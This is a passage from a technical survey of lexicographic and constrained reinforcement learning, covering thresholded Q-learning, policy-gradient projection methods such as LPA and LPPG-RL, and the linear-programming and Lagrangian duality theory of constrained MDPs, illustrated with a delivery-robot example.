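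The update for objective i looks ahead only to actions that the more important objectives accept:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, b)], with b in Δᵢ₋₁(s′)

By Theorem 1, the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. The sets of states and actions are finite.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1.
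4. For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
5. The tolerance is positive and smaller than every gap |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a′)| between the true values of two actions in the same state.

The proof applies the 1998 argument to each objective in order, using the tolerance to fill in the missing step. Eventually the errors in the top table are small enough that the estimates of tied actions lie within ε of each other and those of all other actions lie further away. From then on, the filter keeps exactly the actions that are best on the first objective. Updates to the second table are then ordinary Q-learning in a smaller MDP that contains only those actions, so it converges too, and the same argument applies to each remaining objective.

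The strict order also removes a fault of the thresholded method, in which the agent judged each action by assuming it would act safely afterwards, but then did not act safely. Once the filter is correct, all the actions it accepts are equally good for the higher objectives, so the agent loses nothing on those objectives whichever accepted action it takes later. The third condition excludes the undiscounted maze in which an agent could wander forever while the goal stayed within reach.

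A learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies the fourth condition only if the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that cause accidents. Skalse and colleagues therefore claim safety only for the final policy, not for the learning process.

### The gap that nobody knows in advance

The fifth condition is the hardest to satisfy because it depends on the true values that the agent is trying to learn. Suppose the first objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and γ is 0.99. An agent 100 steps from the goal loses about 0.0037 by waiting one step, and an agent 500 steps away loses about 0.00007. The tolerance has to be below the smallest such loss in the problem. If it is larger and the second objective rewards waiting, a distant agent may never start toward the goal.

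For the delivery robot, the safety values are 0.92, 0.99 and 1.00, so the smallest gap is 0.01. Any tolerance below that keeps the robot at the depot, as the strict order requires, while a tolerance of 0.02 sends it down route B. A designer who hasn't seen the table can't know which of these behaviours a chosen tolerance will produce.

The proof seems to need only a tolerance smaller than every nonzero gap between actions, which is presumably what Skalse and colleagues mean. Read literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, since tied actions have a gap of zero and no positive tolerance is smaller than that. Without ties on safety, the safety filter would always leave a single action, and the task would never affect the choice.

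They concede that the designer generally cannot determine the upper limit beforehand. Shrinking the tolerance to zero during training might avoid this problem, but if it shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the filter can permanently exclude a tied action. They expect a very slow decrease to work in practice but do not prove that it does.

What they can prove for an arbitrary tolerance is Proposition 1. If the first four conditions hold, then in the limit

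J₁(π\*) − J₁(π) ≤ ε/(1 − γ),

where π is the learned policy, π\* is a lexicographically optimal one and J₁ is the expected discounted total of the first reward. The same bound holds for the second reward. The bound has the same form as Li and Czarnecki's guarantee.

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the loss is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. If the first objective is to avoid failure, its value ranges from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 excludes no policy. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.03 would require a tolerance of 0.0003, and even this would limit the discounted risk only relative to the safest attainable policy.

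The filter can actually cause a large part of the loss that the bound allows. Suppose that at every step the agent can choose between a safe action and a profitable one that fails 0.9% of the time. The two differ by 0.009 on safety, so both pass a filter with a tolerance of 0.01, and the agent takes the profitable one every time. Its discounted risk is then about 0.48, which is within the bound of 1. Over 100 steps it fails in about 60% of runs, even though a policy with no risk was available.

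Skalse and colleagues point out two further gaps in Proposition 1. The policy may keep oscillating instead of converging. The proposition also gives no guarantee for the third objective or any below it, because a loose filter can admit an action that a strict one would have rejected, and that action may be best on the second objective but arbitrarily bad on the third.

### Gradient steps at different speeds

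The other family does without the filter and adjusts the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and Kᵢ(θ) is the quantity that an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm would increase in order to improve reward i. Suppose the agent has already raised the safety objective K₁ as far as it can, to the level k₁. To improve the task without giving that up, it has to solve

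maximise K₂(θ) subject to K₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − ε.

The tolerance ensures that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare, and it shrinks to zero during training. Skalse and colleagues turn the problem into a Lagrangian,

L(θ, λ) = K₂(θ) + λ(K₁(θ) − k₁ + ε),

in which λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on lost safety. The agent moves θ in the direction that increases L and changes the price by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(k₁ − ε − K₁(θ))).

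The Lagrange multiplier on safety rises while safety is below the protected level and falls while it is above. With more objectives, each one gets its own Lagrangian, with a multiplier for every higher-priority objective.

Solving these problems one after another would be slow, so the agent works on all of them at once with different learning rates. The value estimates change fastest, then the policy in response to the first objective, then the Lagrange multipliers, then the policy in response to the second objective, and so on. The ratio of each rate to the one before it tends to zero, so each process can be analyzed as if the faster ones had converged and the slower ones were constant.

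This separation takes a long time to appear. With rates of t^−0.6 and t^−0.9, the second is only about 63 times smaller than the first after a million steps. All rates must also satisfy the two sums in the fourth condition above, as these two do, so an agent with many objectives has to fit many rates into the same narrow range.

In practice, the algorithm combines the gradients of all the objectives into a single gradient, with weights that depend on the Lagrange multipliers. So at any moment the agent is maximising a weighted sum of the objectives, as it would with a penalty for failure, but the algorithm sets the weights and keeps adjusting them.

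### What the policy-based agent inherits

By Theorem 3, if the underlying algorithm reaches an approximate optimum with a single reward, the lexicographic version reaches an approximate lexicographic optimum under the same conditions. The size of the error depends on how well the networks can represent the policy and its values. If the underlying algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, the same is true of the lexicographic version.

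Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO. Lexicographic A2C (LA2C) has a local convergence guarantee. It requires, among other things, that there are finitely many states, that value estimates are linear in chosen features, and that any state can be reached from any other under every policy. The last condition rules out a permanent failure state unless the run restarts. Lexicographic PPO (LPPO) has a global convergence guarantee for two-layer networks, but the error vanishes only as the networks' width goes to infinity.

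A local guarantee is weak for safety because it means only that no small change to the policy makes the agent safer. A robot that has learned route A, with its 8% failure rate, may meet this condition if every slight variation of the route is worse and route B is completely different. The Lagrangian then maintains route A's level of safety, because k₁ is the level that training reached.

The proof also assumes that the weighted sum of the objectives has no suboptimal local maxima where gradient ascent could get stuck, as is true of each objective on its own. This does not follow in general, since two functions with one peak each can add up to a function with two. The conclusion still seems to hold when all objectives share a discount factor, because their weighted sum is then the value of a single combined reward, to which the original single-reward result applies.

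### The experiments of 2022

Skalse and colleagues first measured how learning time grows with the number of rewards. On randomly generated MDPs with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards.

They then compared three lexicographic agents with three constrained ones on simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. The lexicographic agents were LA2C, LPPO and LDQN, a neural-network version of the Q-value method. All three had to minimise cost first and maximise reward second. The constrained methods had fixed limits:

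- RCPO, by Tessler and colleagues (2019), maximises reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit.
- AproPO, by Miryoosefi and colleagues (2019), looks for a policy whose expected reward and cost both lie in a given range.
- The value-at-risk method, by Chow and colleagues (2017), keeps the cost of a run below a limit with a given probability, here 95%.

In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The cost limit was 10. Every method except the value-at-risk one learned a fairly safe policy. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as agents that ignored the cost. RCPO and AproPO came next. LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost more but earned less reward.

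In GridNav, the agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. LDQN was the safest but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and the value-at-risk method, and earned the most reward. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

Under a strict lexicographic order, LDQN did best in GridNav, because no amount of reward can make up for a slightly higher cost. The tolerance Skalse and colleagues chose may have contributed to this result. They set it to 5% of the best Q-value in the current state, which is close to zero if an agent can avoid nearly all cost by keeping away from the unsafe squares.

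In the third task, Intersection, a car must cross a junction in dense traffic. It earns a reward of 10 for arriving and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. All the methods learned to earn more reward than an agent that drove at random, but none was safer. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the lexicographic agents turn to the second objective when the first is too difficult. That description is generous, because the car drives on to its destination without having learned to avoid collisions. The limit for RCPO was also very loose, at an average of one collision per run.

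These results are from 2022 and from small networks. Theorem 1 does not cover them, because the LDQN agent did not use a table and kept exploring at a fixed rate of 5%. The cost comparison also slightly favours the lexicographic agents, because they are rewarded for lowering cost below RCPO's limit and RCPO is not. Skalse and colleagues plot average cost and average reward but do not report how many runs exceeded a limit, and the lexicographic agents had no limit.

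### Slack for the whole run

Seven years earlier, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, had worked with slack on purpose. Theirs is a planning method, so it needs to know the transition probabilities. The designer chooses how much total value δ an objective may lose, and the planner turns this into an allowance for each step:

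η = (1 − γ)δ

In each state, the planner keeps the actions whose value is within η of the best. If it loses η at every step, the losses add up to η/(1 − γ), which is δ. This reverses the calculation behind Proposition 1, so the designer can set a limit δ on the total loss and derive the per-step slack η = (1 − γ)δ. At γ = 0.99, a total slack of 0.2 allows 0.002 per step, whereas Li and Czarnecki allowed 0.2 at every step.

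Wray and colleagues also allow the ranking to depend on the state. In their example, a car with a partial autopilot minimises travel time when its driver is alert and the effort of manual driving when the driver is tired. The bound on slack assumes that the planner has finished with all the higher objectives. When there are several rankings, convergence of the whole method also depends on the assumption that the region of states with the largest error converges first and then stays fixed. Otherwise, a change of plan in one region can upset the plan in another, which can then upset the plan in the first. Wray and colleagues show that the final plan is a Nash equilibrium between the regions, meaning that no region can do better by changing only its own part of the plan.

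They tested the planner on road maps of ten cities, with ten seconds of slack on the expected travel time. In the Boston example, the plan took direct roads when the driver was alert and longer roads suited to the autopilot when the driver was tired. The other results concern computing time. For New York, with 3,608 states, planning took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and about nine minutes on a graphics card.

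A designer can also rank safety below the task. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein do this with the same kind of model to reduce an agent's harmful side effects. Slack then limits how much task performance the agent may give up to avoid harm, but nothing limits the harm itself.

Wray and colleagues remark that designers may relax the strict per-step allowance in practice. Relaxing it gives up the guarantee, but keeping it can produce poor plans. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) summarises a finding by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) that plans based on local slack can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

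Both problems appear in the earlier example of ten stages, each with a profitable option that fails 3% of the time. For a total slack of 3% and γ = 0.99, the strict allowance is 0.0003 per step, so the planner rejects every profitable option, however much it might earn. If the designer relaxes the allowance to 0.03 per step, all ten options pass and the total risk returns to about 26%.

Pineda and colleagues avoid the choice by applying slack once, to the expected total from the starting state. Their procedure solves a series of constrained problems:

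1. Find the lowest attainable expected value of the first cost, V₁\*.
2. Minimise the second cost subject to a first cost of at most V₁\* + δ₁.
3. Add the second result plus its own slack as another constraint, and continue with the third cost.

In the ten-stage example the planner could then spend the whole 3% at the stage where it earns the most.

As in any CMDP, the best policy may have to be random, and finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. In a two-road example by Miura and colleagues, randomising within a slack of 0.3 reduces the second cost from 1 to 0.7.

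Miura and colleagues sped up the procedure by searching only relevant states. On rescue problems with tens of millions of states, linear programming solved none within an hour, while the search methods solved 17 to 28 of the 30 instances in each setting and generated only a few thousand states on average. As the slack increased, the exact plans traded one cost for another gradually, while the plans from local slack tended to change abruptly.

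### Ranking runs by their worst step

All the methods so far add up costs, but sometimes the highest cost of a single step matters more than the total. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning method that first minimises the expected maximum cost of any step on the way to a goal, then the expected total cost.

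The Bellman equation fails for the maximum. Suppose the agent has just taken a step that cost 30, and the worst step still to come will cost either 10 or 50 with equal probability. The expected future maximum is 30, so taking the larger of that and the cost of the last step gives 30. But the run's maximum will be either 30 or 50, an average of 40. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the highest cost so far to the state, much as Tercan and Prabhu's driver had to keep track of the toll budget.

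Another difficulty is that once the agent has taken a step with a cost of 30, further steps with costs of 30 or less leave its objective unchanged. If the goal lies behind a step with a higher cost, the agent does better by circling than by reaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the agent a deadline and a large penalty for missing the goal. In their first example, the deadline is 200 steps and the penalty is a million, while step costs range from 20 to 90.

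The agent must complete its mission with probability 1, but its moves sometimes slip, so every policy has some chance of missing the deadline. The penalty therefore trades failure risk against cost, as any fixed penalty does. With a penalty of one million, even an extra 0.007% risk of failure outweighs the largest possible saving on the maximum cost. That is strict enough for a grid, but the designer still set this trade-off by hand.

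In each state, the planner considers the actions left by the higher objectives and keeps those within a tolerance of the best. Zhang and colleagues prove that the calculation converges for a single maximum cost. They do not prove that the ranked version is optimal, and because the tolerance applies at every step, the losses can again add up, here over as many as 200 steps. Their evidence is two grid examples, with one run shown for each. In both, the agent goes through a gateway that costs 30 instead of one that costs 90.

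### When the attainable level of safety is unknown

Strict rankings have some support from theory. Bowling and colleagues showed earlier that constraints can violate the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops that axiom and identifies a condition under which representing an agent's preferences in an MDP takes a ranked pair of rewards, because no single reward can do it. The result doesn't settle whether the top objective should also have a threshold.

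Skalse and colleagues argue against setting a limit on practical grounds, since a designer may want the safest possible policy without knowing how safe a policy can be. A 3% limit on failure probability cannot be met if the best attainable is 5%, and it may be needlessly lax if 0.1% is attainable with little loss on other objectives. Miura and colleagues make a similar point about planning. Under mild assumptions, a ranking with slack always has an optimal policy that reaches the goal, whereas a constrained problem has no solution if its limit is too tight.

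This is a good argument against the CMDP, but a much weaker one against the thresholded order. If no policy reaches 0.97 on safety, the thresholded order picks the safest policy, as a strict order would. The two orders differ only when the threshold is attainable. The strict order then keeps increasing safety, however much task performance is lost, while the thresholded order stops at the level the designer set.

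A method without thresholds cannot express that level. Tercan and Prabhu distinguish a threshold from slack, which is measured relative to the best achievable value. A slack of 0.03 on failure allows a 3% failure rate if perfect safety is attainable, but 13% if the best policy fails in 10% of runs, and the designer learns which only after solving the first problem. Such a slack therefore does not guarantee that a policy meets a regulator's 3% limit.

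The policy-based method could probably accommodate both wishes. The agent protects the safety level k₁ that it reached in training, and a designer could replace k₁ with the smaller of k₁ and a threshold. The agent would then give up safety only down to the threshold, and would keep its best level if it never reached the threshold. Skalse and colleagues do not analyse this variant, and a poor local optimum for safety would still go unnoticed unless someone compared k₁ with the required level.

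## Gradient projection for ordered objectives

Thresholded Q-learning goes wrong because its filter tests one action at a time against a limit meant for the whole run. Policy-gradient methods need no filter. To improve objective i, they estimate the gradient ∇Fᵢ of its expected total Fᵢ(θ) from runs of the current policy and move the parameters θ a small step in that direction. In the two-stage example, where the agent spent 8 from a budget of 5, such a method would measure the total of 8 and reduce it. It doesn't need the optimal Q-function, which gives the best attainable value of each action.

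The task gradient often points towards higher risk, and an update that followed it would undo progress on safety. Projection methods change the update only as much as needed to prevent this.

### An early version without a ranking

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (Uchibe and Doya, 2009) maximises one average reward while keeping others at or above thresholds. When a constraint is active, the method removes the part of the task gradient that would change the constrained reward and adds a separate step to restore any violated constraint.

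In 20 runs on a small MDP with three states and three constraints, gradient projection met the constraints early in training and found the best policy. A simpler rule, which followed the gradient of a violated constraint whenever there was one, met the constraints later and never maximised the task reward, because it rarely followed the task reward's gradient. Maximising the sum of all rewards earned the most task reward but violated one constraint.

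*Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (Uchibe and Doya, 2008) had already applied constrained policy gradients to small wheeled robots that had to avoid collisions and collect battery packs. The robots needed about 130 minutes to learn to forage and were also slow to learn to avoid collisions, so here too the thresholds apply only to the final policy.

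This method does not rank its constraints by importance, even when choosing which to drop or ignore. If projection reduces the task gradient to zero, the 2009 version may drop a constraint chosen by its Lagrange multiplier. Tercan and Prabhu describe the 2008 version as ignoring the most violated constraints until a projection exists.

### A safety angle

Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) adds a ranking and a margin. The margin is necessary because a step of finite size can reduce safety even in a direction where safety has zero derivative. On a round hill, for example, a straight step along the contour line ends slightly downhill because the contour curves away.

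Suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y, its safety is F₁ = −½(x² + y²), and the threshold is −0.5. At the point (−1, 0), safety is exactly at the threshold and its gradient a is (1, 0). Let the task gradient g be (−3, 4), which makes an angle φ of about 127° with a. Removing the part of g that opposes a leaves (0, 4), which is tangent to the safety contour.

LPA instead accepts only directions within 90° − Δ of the safety gradient. These directions form a cone around a, and Δ is the safety angle. If g lies outside the cone, the closest point inside it is

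gᵖ = (cos Δ / sin φ) sin(Δ + φ) [g + a(‖g‖/‖a‖)(sin φ tan Δ − cos φ)].

The bracket adds enough of the safety gradient to reach the edge of the cone. With Δ = 10° it equals (0.71, 4). The factor in front, here about 0.84, shortens the vector to (0.59, 3.37). The table compares the three directions for a step size of 0.1, with the task gain estimated from the gradient alone.

| Direction | Vector | Safety after the step | Estimated task gain |
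|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient | (−3, 4) | −0.925 | 2.50 |
| Along the contour (Δ = 0) | (0, 4) | −0.580 | 1.60 |
| Cone with Δ = 10° | (0.59, 3.37) | −0.499 | 1.17 |

Only the cone keeps safety above −0.5, at the price of about a quarter of the progress that the contour direction offers. It does so only because the step is short. Tercan and Prabhu derive the limit

α ≤ 2 sin Δ ‖∇F₁‖ / (L sin(Δ + φ) ‖∇F₂‖),

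where α is the step size and L limits how fast the gradients can change. With L = 1, as for the safety function here, the limit is about 0.102. A step of 0.2 in the same direction would take safety down to −0.615. At Δ = 2° the limit falls to 0.018, and at Δ = 0 it is zero. It also shrinks with the safety gradient, so a threshold close to the best attainable safety forces very small steps.

### One threshold after another

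At each update LPA goes through four steps:

1. Find the most important objective that is still below its threshold, or take the last objective if there is none.
2. Compute that objective's gradient.
3. Project it onto the cone of each more important objective in turn.
4. Take the step if the result lies in all the cones, and otherwise stop.

For the delivery robot, LPA would ignore the reward while safety was at 0.92. Once safety reached 0.97, it would follow the reward gradient while still protecting safety.

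This basic version also protects safety beyond the threshold. Steps inside the cone tend to raise satisfied objectives further, and a robot whose safety has risen to 0.99 cannot return to 0.97 for more reward, even if 0.97 meets the threshold. Tercan and Prabhu therefore propose an active-constraint rule, which protects an objective only while it is within a buffer b of its threshold.

In a test with two functions of two parameters, the threshold for the first function was −0.5. Without the rule, the algorithm finished at −0.450 on the first function and −0.580 on the second. With the rule and a buffer of 0.01, it finished at −0.496 and −0.554, giving up unneeded surplus on the first function to improve the second. But its path zigzagged because it repeatedly lowered the first function too much and had to correct itself.

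### What Proposition 5.1 assumes

Proposition 5.1 covers the version without the active-constraint rule. If every objective is concave and L-smooth and the steps are small enough, each update raises the current objective without lowering any that have met their thresholds. This continues until the current objective reaches its maximum or no direction lies within 90° − Δ of all the relevant gradients. The algorithm stops there, even if a less conservative step could still improve the task.

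A concave function has no lower peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck, and an L-smooth function has a gradient that changes at a limited rate. Objectives are rarely concave in a policy's parameters. Even a policy with one parameter θ, which takes the safer of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), isn't concave, because that curve bends upwards for negative θ. Tercan and Prabhu's experiments used two-layer neural networks as policies.

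The inequality that protects satisfied objectives needs only smoothness, so it could still hold in a smooth network with exact gradients and short steps. Concavity ensures that gradient ascent reaches an attainable threshold. Without it, the robot could get stuck on route A, as it could under LA2C's local guarantee, and never get as far as the task.

Tercan and Prabhu's implementation also departs from the proposition by passing the projected direction to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step separately. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, −2) and the projected direction is (4, 1). A plain step in the projected direction raises safety, but Adam's first step moves both parameters by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1), which lowers safety.

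Their learning algorithm, a version of the basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE, also compares the thresholds with the total from a single run. This cannot work for a failure probability, because one delivery has a safety value of either 0 or 1, never 0.97. On route A, the threshold would be met in 92% of runs, and after each of those the algorithm would move on to increasing the reward. An average over 1,000 runs would estimate a 3% failure rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point, but each update would need 1,000 runs.

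### Mazes and fruit

The experiments used the kinds of problem on which thresholded Q-learning fails. In one maze, the first objective was to avoid penalty tiles and the second was to finish quickly. Seven of ten training runs, each with a different random seed, produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. In the other maze, the first objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid the tiles. Only four of ten runs reached that success rate after 4,000 training episodes.

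This is an improvement on thresholded Q-learning, but with a 90% success rate, one run in ten still fails. In a successful seed on the second maze, the rate of reaching the goal fell at first while the agent learned to avoid the tiles. Tercan and Prabhu attribute this to the agent trying out policies that do nothing. The proposition rules out such a fall in a satisfied objective, so its guarantee did not hold for the network.

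The third task was the fruit tree, on which thresholded Q-learning had failed. LPA found the required fruit with a suitable safety angle but failed with an angle of zero, which corresponds to Uchibe and Doya's projection. The results, averaged over three seeds, depended strongly on the angle, which the designer has to guess instead of a penalty for each failure.

### LPPG-RL

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object to the thresholds. In their view, both LPA and the policy-based method of Skalse and colleagues need settings that match the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Their own method looks for the direction d closest to the gradient gₙ of the current objective, subject to

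gᵢ · d ≥ −εᵢ

for that objective and every more important one. They set the tolerances εᵢ to zero, so a step may not lower any of these objectives to a first approximation. This is projection with Δ = 0 again.

LPPG-RL solves for all the constraints together, whereas LPA projects onto each cone once. A single pass may miss a direction that satisfies every constraint, because repairing one can break another that was already repaired. LPPG-RL uses Dykstra's algorithm, which cycles through the constraints repeatedly. Before projecting onto a constraint again, it undoes the change made by the last projection onto that constraint. The direction converges to the closest permitted one. With one goal and two constraints, this took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver. At 50 goals, the two were about equally fast.

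The other new part, subproblem exploration, chooses which objective to improve. At each update, the algorithm picks an objective N at random and tries to improve it while protecting those ranked above it. If no update direction does both, the algorithm moves up to objective N − 1. It can therefore work on any objective from the start of training, whereas LPA doesn't work on the task until safety has met its threshold.

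The paper's convergence theorem does not cover any nonzero step when a projection was necessary. The theorem requires a step size of at most 2gᵢ · d/(Lᵢ‖d‖²) for every protected objective. After a necessary projection, d lies on the boundary of some constraint, where gᵢ · d is zero, so the maximum step size is also zero. This happens in the worked example, where (1, 0) · (0, 4) = 0. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the change in each objective, but in the same situation that bound is negative, so it does not rule out a loss.

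### Results against earlier methods

Qiu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated square with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, in that order of priority. The table gives average scores over ten seeds after a million training steps. An agent that stays on the map for a whole run scores 100 on the first objective, and one that avoids the obstacle throughout scores 0 on the second.

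| Method | On the map | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO, by Skalse and colleagues | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to go around the obstacle. With two goals, it was also the only one to complete all four objectives, whichever goal ranked higher. Without subproblem exploration, the agent did better on the less important goal than on the more important one, 604 against 199. In the two-goal task, LPA avoided the obstacle and reached the first goal but not the second. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing its thresholds, so the comparison measures their choice of thresholds as well as the algorithm.

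Qiu and colleagues describe the outcome as zero constraint violation. In the one-goal test, that is true of hitting the obstacle but not of leaving the map. Leaving the map ends a run early, so an average of 98 means some runs left it. With two goals, the averages were 96 and 97. They blame leftover exploration noise, but we cannot tell from the scores how many runs broke the rule.

The objectives in a simulated humanoid task were staying upright, moving forward and saving energy, in that order of priority. LPPG-RL beat ordinary PPO on speed (108 against 62) and energy use (16 against 27). On staying upright, LPPG-RL scored 543 and PPO 571, a difference well within the spread between seeds, so the ranking brought no measurable gain on the top objective.

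*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies projection to language models. A student model writes an answer, several reward functions score it, and a specialist model corrects it token by token. The algorithm picks the specialist for the highest-ranked reward on which the answer falls short, and changes the correction wherever it conflicts with a specialist for a higher-ranked reward. This constrains the direction of each correction but does not by itself keep an average reward above a fixed level.

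### No threshold to tune, and none to set

LPPG-RL trains without thresholds, but Qiu and colleagues apply them when they evaluate it. Under a strict lexicographic order, LPA ranks above LPPG-RL because it scores 100 for staying on the map and LPPG-RL scores 98, so the obstacle objective doesn't affect the ranking. Qiu and colleagues can call their policy the best only because they mark each objective as completed or not, and 98 counts as completed.

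LPPG-RL takes no threshold, so a user with a fixed failure bound cannot specify it. If the delivery robot used LPPG-RL, half of its updates would aim to raise safety and the other half could not lower it, apart from errors in the steps. Nothing would stop safety from rising past 0.97, so the robot should end up at the depot, as under any strict order. The tolerances εᵢ do not help, because they limit the loss per update and not the total. A permitted loss of 0.0001 per update can add up to 0.1 after 1,000 updates.

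LPA does allow the 3%, as do the trust-region methods for cost limits. A designer could also combine the two projection methods, using LPA's thresholds to decide which objectives need protection and Dykstra's algorithm, which also works for cones, to find the direction. Neither paper tests this combination. The policy's failure rate would need a separate check whichever method produced it, and 100 test runs without a failure would not be enough, because a policy that fails 3% of the time passes such a test about one time in twenty.

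## Constrained Markov decision processes and Lagrange multipliers

The standard theory of constrained MDPs (CMDPs), which maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, comes from Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). When the transition probabilities are known and there are not too many states, a computer can find an optimal policy that meets the limit exactly. Learning algorithms instead search for the right Lagrange multiplier. Many theorems about these algorithms concern an average over training, which can differ a great deal from the policy someone ends up using.

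### A linear program over visits

Altman's method describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The numbers x(s, a) are the policy's occupancy measure. The expected total reward, V = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), and the expected total cost, C = Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), are both linear in them.

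The numbers cannot be arbitrary, because an agent has to reach a state before it can act there. Every visit to a state s′ either starts the run or follows an action one step earlier:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

Here ρ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, give the resulting linear program, up to a scaling factor of 1 − γ. A solver maximises Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) over all x that are nonnegative, satisfy this flow equation in every state and keep Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) at or below d. Dividing then gives the policy:

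π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

Suppose the delivery robot goes out every day until its first failure, with γ = 0.9. The only state that matters is the one in which the robot still works, so there are three unknowns, for route A, route B and staying put. They must satisfy

x_A + x_B + x₀ = 1 + 0.9(0.92x_A + 0.99x_B + x₀).

A robot that always takes A works for about 5.8 discounted days, and one that always takes B works for about 9.2 because it survives longer. If the owner limits the discounted failure probability to 20%, the best solution is x_A ≈ 1.69 and x_B ≈ 6.51. The robot then takes A on about 21% of days.

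The same linear program shows why a CMDP may need a randomised policy, but only a little randomness. A linear program like this has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, where at most as many unknowns are positive as there are equations and binding limits. With n states there are n flow equations, and each state that the agent visits needs at least one positive unknown. Without a limit, that leaves one action per state, so the policy is deterministic. Each limit allows one more positive unknown. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state, the result that Geibel and Wysotzki cite.

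### Convex in visits but not in the policy

The same problem looks much harder when the unknowns are the policy's action probabilities, because these multiply along a run. Suppose an agent faces two doors in a row and earns 1 if it opens both and 0 otherwise. If it opens each door with probability p, it earns p² on average. Always opening earns 1 and never opening earns 0, which average to 1/2. The policy halfway between them, p = 1/2, earns only 1/4, so the value is not concave in the policy.

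Averaging the visits of the two policies avoids this. Half the runs reach the second door, and the agent always opens it. The policy with these visits opens the first door with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1, and it earns 1/2, the average of what the two policies earn. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls this property hidden convexity and uses it to extend the theory to objectives that are not sums of rewards, such as staying close to an expert's pattern of visits.

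### Strong duality and Slater's condition

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price λ on every unit of cost above it:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, maximising the Lagrangian L is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, apart from a constant, so any standard algorithm can solve it. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never below the best reward achievable within the limit, because L is at least as high as the reward for every policy within the limit, and can be higher for a policy strictly below it. Strong duality means that the minimum of D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 equals this best reward.

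For the robot's single decision with its 3% limit,

D(λ) = max(10 − 0.05λ, 6 + 0.02λ, 0.03λ),

with one term each for route A, route B and staying put. The maximum is lowest where the first two terms cross, at the multiplier of about 57.1 found earlier. Its value there is 7.14, the reward of the best mixture.

The problem is not convex in the policy, but it is a linear program in x, so D equals the best attainable reward for some value of the multiplier. In other non-convex problems, D could stay above that reward for every value. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes the result for policies from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain and colleagues, 2019).

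The result holds only if the set of policies is broad enough. If the robot cannot randomise, its best reward within the limit is 6, from route B, but the lowest value of D is still 7.14, so no multiplier can close the gap of 1.14. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) note in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the usual argument for strong duality needs a policy set that includes every rule for choosing action probabilities from the current state. A neural network of limited size can represent only some of these rules. They instead assume that a suitable pair of policy and multiplier exists.

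The usual argument also needs Slater's condition, which requires some policy π̄ to stay strictly below every limit. If its margin is ξ, the best price λ\* satisfies

λ\* ≤ (V(π\*) − V(π̄)) / ξ,

where π\* is the optimal policy. The robot can stay at the depot with a margin of 0.03, so the price is at most 7.14/0.03, or 238. Using route B as π̄, with its margin of 0.02, gives 1.14/0.02, or 57.1, which happens to be the exact price. An algorithm can use such a bound to restrict its search to an interval.

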